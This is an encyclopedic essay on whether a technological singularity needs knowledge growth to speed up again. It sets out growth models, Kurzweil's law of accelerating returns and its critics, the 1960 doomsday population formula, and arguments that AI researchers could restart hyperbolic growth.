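# Does a technological singularity require knowledge growth to speed up again?

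## What a singularity is, and what "requires" could mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress becomes so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. Most writers who expect a singularity think artificial intelligence (AI) will bring it about by taking over the research that produces new technology, including better AI. Human output grew faster and faster for thousands of years, and as far as anyone can tell, so did human knowledge. Some writers argue that this acceleration stopped around the middle of the twentieth century and that a singularity cannot happen until something restarts it. Others deny that it stopped, or that a singularity depends on whether it did.

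The term comes from *John von Neumann*, an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend and fellow mathematician (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. The remark is one sentence long, with no date, mechanism or mention of thinking machines.

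In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and put the likely window at 2005 to 2030. This intelligence might come through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge thought that von Neumann had only normal progress in mind, and that normal progress would merely produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". For Vinge, superhuman minds were what made a singularity. The two founding texts therefore put events in a different order. In Ulam's sentence, acceleration leads up to the singularity, while in Vinge's essay the decisive speed-up comes after the new minds arrive.

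### Definitions in use

Later writers gave the term more meanings. Sandberg counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Five describe a pattern of growth: accelerating change in general; technology that speeds up the making of further technology; an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems build still smarter ones; growing complexity that ends in a crisis; and progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, which few if any people think plausible. Three describe an event or a state: the arrival of superintelligence (minds far beyond the human level), a horizon past which prediction fails, and a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a posthuman society succeeding humanity. The remaining one places the singularity at the middle of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and begins to slow.

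Sandberg found three main clusters in this list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that their strong forms contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future after that arrival is predictable, which believers in the prediction horizon deny. The forecaster also assumes that the new minds will not change the pace, which believers in the intelligence explosion deny.

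Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, instead looked for a common core and proposed that a singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means faster growth in some quantity, which different authors take to be intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output, or the flow of energy through a given mass of matter. Discontinuity means a turning point in history, modelled on the boundary around a black hole, which outside observers cannot see past. An earlier overview by Eden, Steinhart, Pearce and colleagues (2013), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, mentioned only an event or phase that radically changes civilisation, but Eden later explained that superintelligence was implied. It is possible to accept some of the three parts without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden counts among the critics, accepts acceleration and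 superintelligence but sees no reason to call the result a break, since on a cosmic scale it would be one more step in a long series.

In 2026 several heads of AI companies began to apply the word to the present. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported one such statement in July. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, placed the world in its early stages, citing AI that now works at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, compared Altman's remark with those of Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and concluded that they were using the same vocabulary for different positions. Hassabis, for example, had spoken only of "the foothills". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, writes that Silicon Valley's leaders mean a turning point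 at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. This condition is much weaker than Vinge's. Steady growth would eventually meet it, provided that people's ability to adapt does not grow at the same rate.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether growth is merely fast or is itself speeding up is a mathematical distinction, and most models express it with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

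A stands for the stock of knowledge, or for the capability of AI systems. The left-hand side is the amount A gains per unit of time, k sets the pace, and p, the growth exponent, determines how strongly the current level of A affects further gains. (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this exponent as r, and Sandberg writes it as φ.) If p = 0, A gains the same amount every year. If p is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains rise but the percentage growth rate falls. If p = 1, the percentage rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with A, and growth is hyperbolic.

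Suppose that k is 0.02 a year and that A starts at 1, so that growth begins at 2% a year whatever the exponent. With p = 1, the solution is A = e^(0.02t), and A keeps doubling every 35 years. With p = 2, the percentage growth rate is 0.02 times A, so it is 4% a year when A is 2 and 8% when A is 4. The solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years, and A goes to infinity at year 50.

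| Growth exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | never |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | never |
| 1.1 | 33 years | 31 years | 29 years | year 500 |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | year 50 |

For any p above 1, if A starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time 1/((p − 1)k). In the row for p = 1.1, the first doubling takes only about a year less than under exponential growth, so it would be hard to tell the two curves apart using noisy historical data covering one or two doublings, even though only the p = 1.1 curve reaches infinity in finite time. With larger exponents, the difference shows much sooner. A thousandfold increase takes about 345 years at p = 1 and just under 50 at p = 2.

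Mathematicians also use "singularity" for the point at which a quantity becomes infinite, and the shared name has caused confusion. A mathematical singularity is a property of the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that the equation will stop fitting earlier, when a limit it leaves out takes effect. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued against all hyperbolic models because knowledge cannot be infinite. They reasoned that an exponent above 1 gives infinite knowledge at a finite future date and an exponent below 1 gives zero knowledge at a finite past date, which leaves only p = 1. Sandberg replies that a growth model need not hold for all time. Newton's equations of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists treat these as the limits of where the theory applies. That seems right, and it means that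 a hyperbolic model should be judged by how well it fits the period before the singularity. Some curves also outgrow every exponential yet stay finite at every date.

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute growth, the amount gained per year, from relative growth, the percentage gained per year. An economy that grows by a steady 2% accelerates in absolute terms, because it gains more each year than the year before, but not in relative terms. People who say that the acceleration of knowledge has ended generally mean that its relative growth has stopped speeding up, so doubling times no longer shrink. A reader thinking of absolute growth will find this claim absurd, because the world plainly adds more papers, patents and products each year than it did in 1950.

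### What the A in the equation measures

Knowledge growth is the rate at which usable ideas accumulate, but ideas have no standard unit. Counting every paper equally gives the discovery of DNA's structure the same weight as a routine measurement. Under Rescher's law, a proposal from the study of science that Sandberg describes, the number of first-rate findings rises only with the logarithm of total investment in research, while the number of second-rate findings may rise in proportion to that investment. If investment grows exponentially, the total number of findings then grows exponentially too, but the number of important ones grows only linearly. Whether knowledge growth appears to speed up can therefore depend on which findings are counted.

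Researchers therefore use proxies, usually counts of papers and patents, expert judgements of how important discoveries were, and total factor productivity, which is the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Measurement is, if anything, harder for AI. Ord notes that there is no agreed measure of intelligence to use for A, and that many modellers use computing efficiency instead, so they model a growing supply of machine labour of fixed quality.

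Changing what is measured can also change the exponent. In a model that Sandberg reports, the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's knowledge. A fixed number of people working without machine help would then add knowledge at a constant rate, while computer speed grew exponentially. Both measurements would be correct, so applying an exponent estimated from one measure to another needs an argument.

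### Three readings of the claim

"A singularity requires knowledge growth to speed up" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The requirement can be a matter of definition. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, describes a singularity as a future time when progress becomes so fast that the world changes radically. By most accounts, progress is not that fast now, so it would have to speed up. Read this way, the claim is almost impossible to deny, but it leaves open when the speed-up would come and what would cause it.

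Under some of the other definitions, a singularity does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start, eventually passes the human level and keeps going. Onlookers would still be surprised, since people are poor at noticing differences among minds far below their own. This would be a singularity if the term means the arrival of superintelligence, but Eden's formula would exclude it. The example depends on machine progress staying linear after it passes the human level, which is doubtful if anyone then sets the machines to work on AI research.

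The claim can also mean that science must speed up before anyone can build the decisive machines. That depends on how hard those machines are to build, and Vinge's essay was intended to describe a singularity without this precondition. Vinge based the forecast on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware, and expected steady improvement to be sufficient if it continued for long enough. Vinge did fear that engineers would become unable to cope with the complexity of new designs, so that hardware levelled off and nothing ever "woke up". That suggests a weaker precondition, that progress need not accelerate beforehand but must not fade too early. This version is easier to defend, but it could still be hard to meet if a steady trend in hardware or software takes ever more researchers to maintain, because the trend would then end when the supply of researchers stopped growing.

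The acceleration can also be part of the singularity itself. Vinge wrote that "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will be much more rapid", and that the new minds would create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale. In this view, machines that do research cause the speed-up, so nobody should expect to see it before they exist. A singularity then requires strong feedback. If each round of improvement makes the next one only slightly easier, or makes it harder, the percentage rate of growth will not keep rising, however impressive the machines are.

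The practical difference is mostly about timing. If a speed-up in knowledge growth must come before a singularity, and growth really has been flat or falling since 1960, that is serious evidence against an early singularity. It is weak evidence against the view that machine research supplies the acceleration, since on that view growth before such machines is a poor guide to growth after them. It is still some evidence, because whatever made ideas harder for people to find may make them harder for machines to find as well.

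Each reading can concern knowledge in general or AI research alone, and the two could advance at different rates for years. AI might transform the writing of AI software, where a computer can run and check an experiment within hours, while medicine still had to wait for clinical trials and energy projects for construction. Thorstad argues against a hypothesis about the intelligence of artificial agents, which includes no premise about the rest of science. The early model of the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff also covers one technological community, as Sandberg observes, although an explosion there would probably spill over. Ulam's sentence, however, was about technology and human life as a whole. Someone who finds no acceleration in economic productivity and someone who finds sharp acceleration inside AI laboratories may therefore both be correct.

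There are four main positions on the question. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others hold that the acceleration never stopped and that the same trend will lead to a singularity. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), argues that it ended around 1960, when population growth stopped driving it, and that only a new way of turning money into researchers, which AI might provide, could restart it. Vinge, and before him the statistician I. J. Good, expected machines that design better machines to produce their own acceleration, whatever the pace of the rest of science. Thorstad and other sceptics reply that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, for machines as well as people, and that growth will level off long before it amounts to a singularity.

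## The view that knowledge growth never stopped accelerating

In the best-known version of this view, Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. DNA gave biological evolution a record of what had worked, and later stages took far less time. Similarly, engineers use existing computers to design the next generation. Kurzweil also argued that people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up progress further.

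Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. A fixed doubling time gives only exponential growth, but Kurzweil also made the stronger claim that the doubling time is shrinking. It is this stronger claim that contradicts Alexander's view that the acceleration ended around 1960.

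### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that no single method, or "paradigm" as he calls it, can improve exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelling off as it nears its limits. He expects a new paradigm to take over as the old one levels off, so that the series as a whole keeps improving.

Computing is the main example. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They fall into five groups: electromechanical calculators like those used for the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, machines built from separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the fifth group, but speed per dollar had been rising since the first. The growth also accelerated.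 Kurzweil estimated that the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001. He expected transistors to be a few atoms wide by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

In *celebrating* (2020), a reissue of three essays, Kurzweil argues that a successor should be ready by the time a method reaches its limits, because research money moves to alternatives as the method matures and the next method is usually already in use in some niche. For example, transistors already had a firm market in portable radios when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes around 1960.

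Kurzweil applies the same pattern to the production of knowledge. In his view, biological evolution gave way to human technology, and human thinking will give way to a combination of human and machine thinking. He therefore agrees with Alexander that a singularity needs a new way of producing knowledge, but he expects it to arrive on schedule, as the next in an unbroken series of such changes.

New technologies replaced old ones four times in one industry, which shows that successors can arrive, but not that they must. On the forum LessWrong, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that Kurzweil seems to have picked technologies that fit the law and left out many that broke it. One reader objected that this criticism is of little use without examples. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis gives two examples: cars stopped getting faster and pocket calculators stopped getting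 thinner, because buyers no longer wanted more. Kurzweil's 2001 essay applied the law to all technology, but *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) limits it to "information technologies like computing". The narrower law is easier to defend, but it reveals less about knowledge in general.

### Why Kurzweil chose doubly exponential growth

Kurzweil derived the shrinking doubling times in two ways in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The first derivation assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives dA/dt = kA, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computing grows exponentially, so k rises over time. The result is doubly exponential growth, in which the percentage growth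 rate itself grows exponentially. All of the acceleration in this version comes from rising spending, so growth would become exponential again if spending levelled off.

The second derivation uses an equation of the form dA/dt = kA log A and needs no outside budget. Kurzweil's version has an extra term, which does not change the shape of the curve. The factor log A represents a network effect. Kurzweil uses a logarithm because, he reasons, doubling the size of the Internet makes it more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. The percentage growth rate, k log A, rises without limit, but so slowly that A has to be squared for the rate to double, and A stays finite at every date.

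Kurzweil rejected growth exponents above 1, and with them a mathematical singularity, for two reasons. The data for the twentieth century fitted a double exponential, and he found unlimited knowledge hard to picture because the world seems to hold only a limited amount of matter and energy. The second reason is weak, because a doubly exponential curve also outgrows any finite supply of matter and energy, only later. Both kinds of equation must therefore fail at some point.

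Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let computers, instead of a fixed number of people, produce all new knowledge. The computers' speed then becomes infinite at a finite date, although for a while its rise could be mistaken for exponential growth. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced this model with the simpler power equation, with p above 1.

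Some critics treat Kurzweil's law as though it were hyperbolic too. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of 2000, in the fourteen years to 2014, and then the same again in seven. Bess objects in *Appendix L* that if the intervals go on halving, they soon shrink to almost nothing. Halving intervals would add up to 28 years, but the halving comes from Kurzweil's rounded figures. In his underlying model, the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These keep shrinking but never add up to a final date.

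### What the lists of milestones can show

Computing covers little more than a century, so for longer periods Kurzweil relied on lists of turning points in the history of life and technology. A chart in the 2005 book plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. The first gap, from the origin of life to complex cells, is two billion years, and the gap between the personal computer and the World Wide Web is fourteen years. Kurzweil's source notes for the chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, cite research on the dates of particular events, such as the earliest traces of life. Accurate dates do not show that these were the right events to pick, so Kurzweil also combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The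 combined lists produced the same line, and Kurzweil concluded that it did not depend on one person's selection.

Modis had collected those lists and acknowledges their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). Modis pooled 302 events and merged those with similar dates into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet and the human genome. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, which Modis filled in, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. Another was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The astronomer Carl Sagan's list was the only one with its own dates that covered the whole period.

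More lists would not remove the deeper problem that people tend to favor recent events, because they know more about them and care more about them. Suppose someone therefore picks one memorable event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on logarithmic scales. Anyone who spreads events evenly over powers of ten will get this result, even if important events happened at a constant rate. A compiler who did the same in the year 1500 would have found acceleration leading up to 1500. Modis also raises the possibility of a bias toward recent events, after a friend insisted that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet.

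In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the columnist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that "paradigm-busting inventions" should by then have been arriving about once a week. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, because it shows only that something accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. This is correct, since on a logarithmic scale of years ago the expected gap between events shrinks towards zero at the present, whatever the current date. But Drum was asking about thirty years that had already passed, and the reply doesn't explain them. It also means that the chart doesn't support a forecast.

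### Two readings that end in a slowdown

Modis used the same milestones to argue that change is about to slow. The calculation assumes that all milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Shorter gaps then mean more change per milestone. Modis fitted two curves to the result, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of growth along an S-curve. Both fit the past about equally well, but they disagree about what comes next:

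| Milestone after the Internet and the genome | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential here is a function of milestone number, not year. Each gap between milestones is about half the one before, so the dates converge on about 2023, when change becomes infinite. By 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone the exponential predicted for 2009. He took this as evidence for the S-curve, on which change peaked in the 1990s.

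The missing milestones are weaker evidence against the exponential fit than Modis supposed. Modis estimated that the date of infinite change was uncertain by possibly more than twenty years. Also, nobody defined in advance what would qualify as a milestone. A defender of Kurzweil could now propose the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012 and the first large language models a few years later, and a critic could dismiss both as continuations of the computer.

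Modis also disputes that a chain of S-curves can rise indefinitely. The small curves usually fit inside a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Along that larger curve, the life cycles of successive methods are longest in the middle and shorter at both ends. Products that replace each other ever more quickly may therefore be a sign that a technology is nearly exhausted, where Kurzweil would see acceleration. This is a real alternative, but Modis's record shows how hard it is to predict where an S-curve will level off while it is still rising. Modis reported that Internet use had reached its limit in the United States at 72% of the population, would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, and would stop for the time being at 33% elsewhere. Internet use has since gone far beyond all three levels. Modis also argued that a trend which already affects society seriously can grow at most about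 fourteenfold more. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar rose 11,200-fold between 2005 and about 2023.

The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev accepts the historical acceleration and still expects a slowdown. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took Modis's milestones in the version Kurzweil used and converted each gap into a rate, the number of milestones per year. A hyperbola fitted these rates almost perfectly:

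rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

Kurzweil had called this pattern exponential, but the curve reaches infinity in 2029. Korotayev then fitted a curve to a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov had worked independently of Modis, used entirely different and mostly Russian-language sources, and chosen different events for long stretches of prehistory. The best-fitting curve was nearly the same, reaching infinity in 2027. Korotayev had distrusted both lists until he saw how closely the two fits agreed.

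If 2.054 is rounded to 2, the formula places each milestone about halfway between the previous one and 2029. Milestones spread evenly over a logarithmic scale would show the same pattern if the scale ended shortly after the authors were writing. The agreement between Modis and Panov rules out one person's taste as the explanation, but neither that agreement nor the close fit rules out a habit they shared.

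Korotayev does not expect the rate to become infinite. World population also followed a hyperbola until its growth began to slow in the early 1970s, and Korotayev reads the dates around 2027 as the same kind of turning point, with the slowdown starting some decades before them. Panov, using another method, had put the critical date at 2004 and later studied how scientific and technological growth slows down. In an interview during the coronavirus pandemic with IQ.HSE, a site of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, Korotayev said he expected another burst of acceleration in the 2030s, no stronger than that of the 1950s and 1960s, before a longer decline.

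The turning point comes from the comparison with population, not from the milestones. Modis's series has one entry after 1950, the Internet and the genome, dated to 1995. Panov's main list ends in 1950, with one addition for 1991. These are too few points to settle the central dispute, which is whether growth kept accelerating after the middle of the twentieth century.

### Kurzweil's dated forecasts

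Kurzweil's forecasts are a better test because he attached dates to them. Those below come from the 2001 essay, the 2005 book and another piece from about the same time.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2009 computers disappear from view and glasses or contact lenses write images onto the retina | Wrong |
| By 2010 a supercomputer matches the brain's raw computing power | About two years late, on Kurzweil's estimate of that power |
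| By 2019 Moore's law ends and three-dimensional chips take over | Partly right: shrinking has slowed but continues, and manufacturers stack memory in layers |
| By about 2023 $1,000 buys the brain's raw computing power | Missed by a factor of about twenty |
| By the mid-2020s software can effectively model human intelligence | Roughly on time for many tasks, though not by the expected route |
| By the end of the 2020s computers pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation | Language models have passed short versions |
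| By 2030 microscopic robots scan the brain from inside | Not in sight |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 was his least successful, but it concerned products, which depend on what people want to buy. His forecasts about machine intelligence have held up much better than most critics expected in 2005. He thought the most promising approach was to scan the brain and copy its methods, but he also described training large neural networks to read the world's documents, which is close to what happened. He still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. AI systems now prove major theorems and complete software tasks that take skilled people a day, so the 2029 date no longer seems far-fetched.

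The forecast for computing power per dollar bears most directly on acceleration, and Kurzweil's own figures are evidence against the law. The formula he published in 2001 and 2005 implies a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. *The Singularity is Nearer* gives the actual rise as about 11,200-fold, a doubling every sixteen months instead of the twelve the formula required. Growth stayed exponential and very fast, but the doubling time, which had been falling for a century, became longer. Kurzweil presents the figure as proof that the world is on schedule, but it supports only continued exponential growth, not the doubly exponential growth that made the law one of acceleration.

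### From computing power to knowledge

Even a perfect record in computing would not show whether knowledge had grown at the same pace. Kurzweil's model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers. He calls this conservative because a good innovation usually multiplies a computer's power instead of adding a fixed amount. The assumption is conservative for predicting computing power from knowledge, but using it to infer knowledge from computing power would tend to overstate how fast knowledge grew. If each new idea multiplies power by a similar factor, ideas arriving at a steady rate are enough for exponential growth, as in Moravec's case of people working without machine help.

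Counted this way, the fall in the doubling time from three years to one means that useful ideas about computers arrived roughly three times as fast in 2001 as before 1950. Over the same period, by Kurzweil's account, the industry grew from a handful of projects to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue. This is acceleration, but it is modest for so large an increase in effort, and it covers only one field.

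The inference from computing to other fields is weaker still. In a comment on the economics site Econlib (2005), Barkley Rosser pointed out that innovations can arrive twice as fast without productivity growing twice as fast, if each unit of research effort yields less and less. Cheaper computing helps researchers in most fields, but how much depends on how far calculation was holding them back. Kurzweil's computing data therefore cannot replace direct measures of knowledge, such as papers, patents and productivity.

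## The view that a new paradigm must restart the acceleration

Kurzweil explains the long acceleration by better tools. Alexander explains it by more people, which leads to the opposite conclusion about the present. Tools went on improving after 1960, but population growth stopped speeding up, and in Alexander's view the acceleration of output and technology ended with it. The argument has six steps:

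1. More people produce more new ideas.
2. For most of history, new ideas raised output and higher output fed more people, so growth was hyperbolic.
3. The loop broke when extra wealth stopped producing extra people.
4. Growth has since been steady or slower.
5. Machines that do research would turn money into researchers, which would close the loop and make growth hyperbolic again.
6. Nothing else would have this effect.

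If all six steps are true, a singularity requires such machines or another new paradigm with the same effect. Alexander argues for the first five steps but hardly discusses the sixth, although the claim that a singularity requires a new paradigm depends on it.

### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for a single curve that fitted them. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. The three researchers thought that people might be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The researchers therefore let the percentage growth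 rate rise with the number of people, and obtained this formula:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the world's population and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. The growth exponent p in the equation dA/dt = kA^p is just above 2, so each doubling takes about half of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. That happens at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. According to von Foerster and colleagues, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

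The formula gives about 96 billion people for the start of 2025, when the actual number was about 8.2 billion. Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect an infinite population. They wanted governments to find a way to hold population steady, which they thought would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), published as the date arrived, reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

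Alexander wrote that population left the curve in 1961, but this happened later. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. The growth rate fell behind the formula before the population did. The formula requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined.

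Hyperbolic population growth would have ended within a few decades even if people had gone on having as many children as they could feed. By 2017 the formula requires the population to grow 10% a year, and no human population can double every seven years through births alone. The drop in births in the twentieth century ended hyperbolic growth sooner, but a feedback loop that depends on human reproduction could never have reached a singularity.

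### How people and ideas fed each other

Alexander reads the 1960 paper as a theory of inventors, in which each person has some chance of making a discovery. The paper contains little about invention beyond the observation that technology had always proved adequate to feed whoever was alive. The economist Michael Kremer built a fuller model in 1993. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes it as combining two older ideas. One, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until it uses up any surplus food, so income per person stays near subsistence. The other is that a larger population contains more inventors, and everyone can use an invention without using it up.

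A simplified version shows why this produces hyperbolic growth. Suppose that the amount of land is fixed and that output equals A × P^(2/3), where A is technology and P is population. Output per person is then A / P^(1/3). If this stays at subsistence level, P must rise with the cube of A, so a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. Now suppose that each person raises technology by the same tiny percentage every year. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to P, and population grows three times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is proportional to P as well:

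dP/dt = cP^2

The growth exponent is 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues found in the data. Garfinkel (2020) criticizes the model in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, but points out that growth is still hyperbolic if each person adds only a fixed amount to technology rather than a constant percentage. In that case, the growth rate of population rises with P^(2/3). Each improvement feeds extra people, who more than make up for the smaller effect of each new idea.

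Researchers in this field often write the exponent as B = p − 1, so growth is hyperbolic when B is above 0. Kremer assembled population figures going back a million years and, according to Roodman, estimated B at 1.03 in one version of the analysis and 1.22 in another.

### When the loop broke

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, looked at economic output instead of population. Christiano, in *Hyperbolic growth*, used estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad DeLong to list how long each doubling had taken since the year 0:

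| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |
| Not yet complete when Christiano wrote | More than 20 |

Alexander plotted similar figures on logarithmic scales, counting years back from 2020. Until around 1960, the points formed a nearly straight line heading for a doubling time of zero early in the twenty-first century. They then turned away from that line. The choice of 2020 affects how sharp the turn looks, and Kurzweil's chart of milestones has the same weakness. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* avoids the problem by plotting doubling times against the size of the economy. On that graph, too, growth rates rise roughly in line with size over the long run. Christiano's list also needs no reference year, and its doubling times fall for most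 of two thousand years and then stop falling.

Alexander's explanation is that machines only partly replaced the missing people. A tractor raises output as much as many extra farmhands would, but it doesn't add the few inventors who would have come from among those farmhands and their children. Industrial economies therefore became richer without adding inventors in proportion. They can still turn some money into researchers by sending more people to college, but if one person in a thousand does research, that share can double only about ten times before everyone does.

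The date of the break is less certain than the title of Alexander's essay suggests. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates it to around 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they became richer. Income per person in those economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year since about 1900. World output kept accelerating for longer, partly because population was still growing faster in poorer countries and partly because countries such as Japan grew quickly by adopting technology from elsewhere. Such adoption spreads knowledge but adds little to it. The break in world output growth around 1960 is therefore poor evidence that the production of new knowledge changed then. If output per person in the leading economies is the better guide, the acceleration had ended two generations earlier.

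The United States is a harder case for the claim that population growth drives progress. By Roodman's figures, its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year on average. A defender of the loop can reply that Americans use ideas from everywhere and that a rising share of people went into research. Davidson gives a similar account, in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while new ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. That seems plausible, but it means progress depends on the number of researchers rather than the number of people. It also suggests that steady growth is fragile, since the number of researchers cannot keep growing exponentially once population levels off. Alexander's steps 3 and 4 therefore suggest a further slowdown unless a new source of researchers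 appears.

### Turning money into researchers

Alexander thinks AI could be that source. A richer society could buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, and their discoveries would make it richer still. The AIs would need to be good enough to do research and cheap enough to run in large numbers, but not much more intelligent than people. Human reproduction would no longer limit how fast this loop runs, though other things might. AI companies now use their own systems for part of their research, so this step is no longer purely hypothetical.

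Davidson examined the idea in more detail by asking whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some time before 2100, which Davidson calls explosive growth. At 30% a year, the economy doubles about every two and a half years. One argument for explosive growth closely follows Alexander's. In the old loop, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, they could take their place in the loop. Since growth accelerated under the old loop, Davidson expects by default that it would accelerate under the new one.

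A separate argument starts from models that economists built to explain steady modern growth. In these models, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, because the number of workers who can operate them is limited. If machines need no workers, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Suppose that output is A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, and that a fraction s of output goes into building more machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock then grows at a rate of s × A. With s at 0.25 and A at 0.2, it grows by 5% a year. If A doubles, it grows by 10%, so growth speeds up whenever technology improves. This argument doesn't depend on data from before the Industrial Revolution, so it remains useful even if those data turn out to be worthless.

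Davidson also argues that 120 years of steady growth in the leading economies is not enough to rule out another acceleration, because nobody fully understands why growth sped up in the past. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

Most experts on economic growth disagree with this view. In a survey that Davidson cites, every one of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. The survey also gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain and that stagnation was also highly plausible, which is a much weaker claim than saying a new loop would certainly work.

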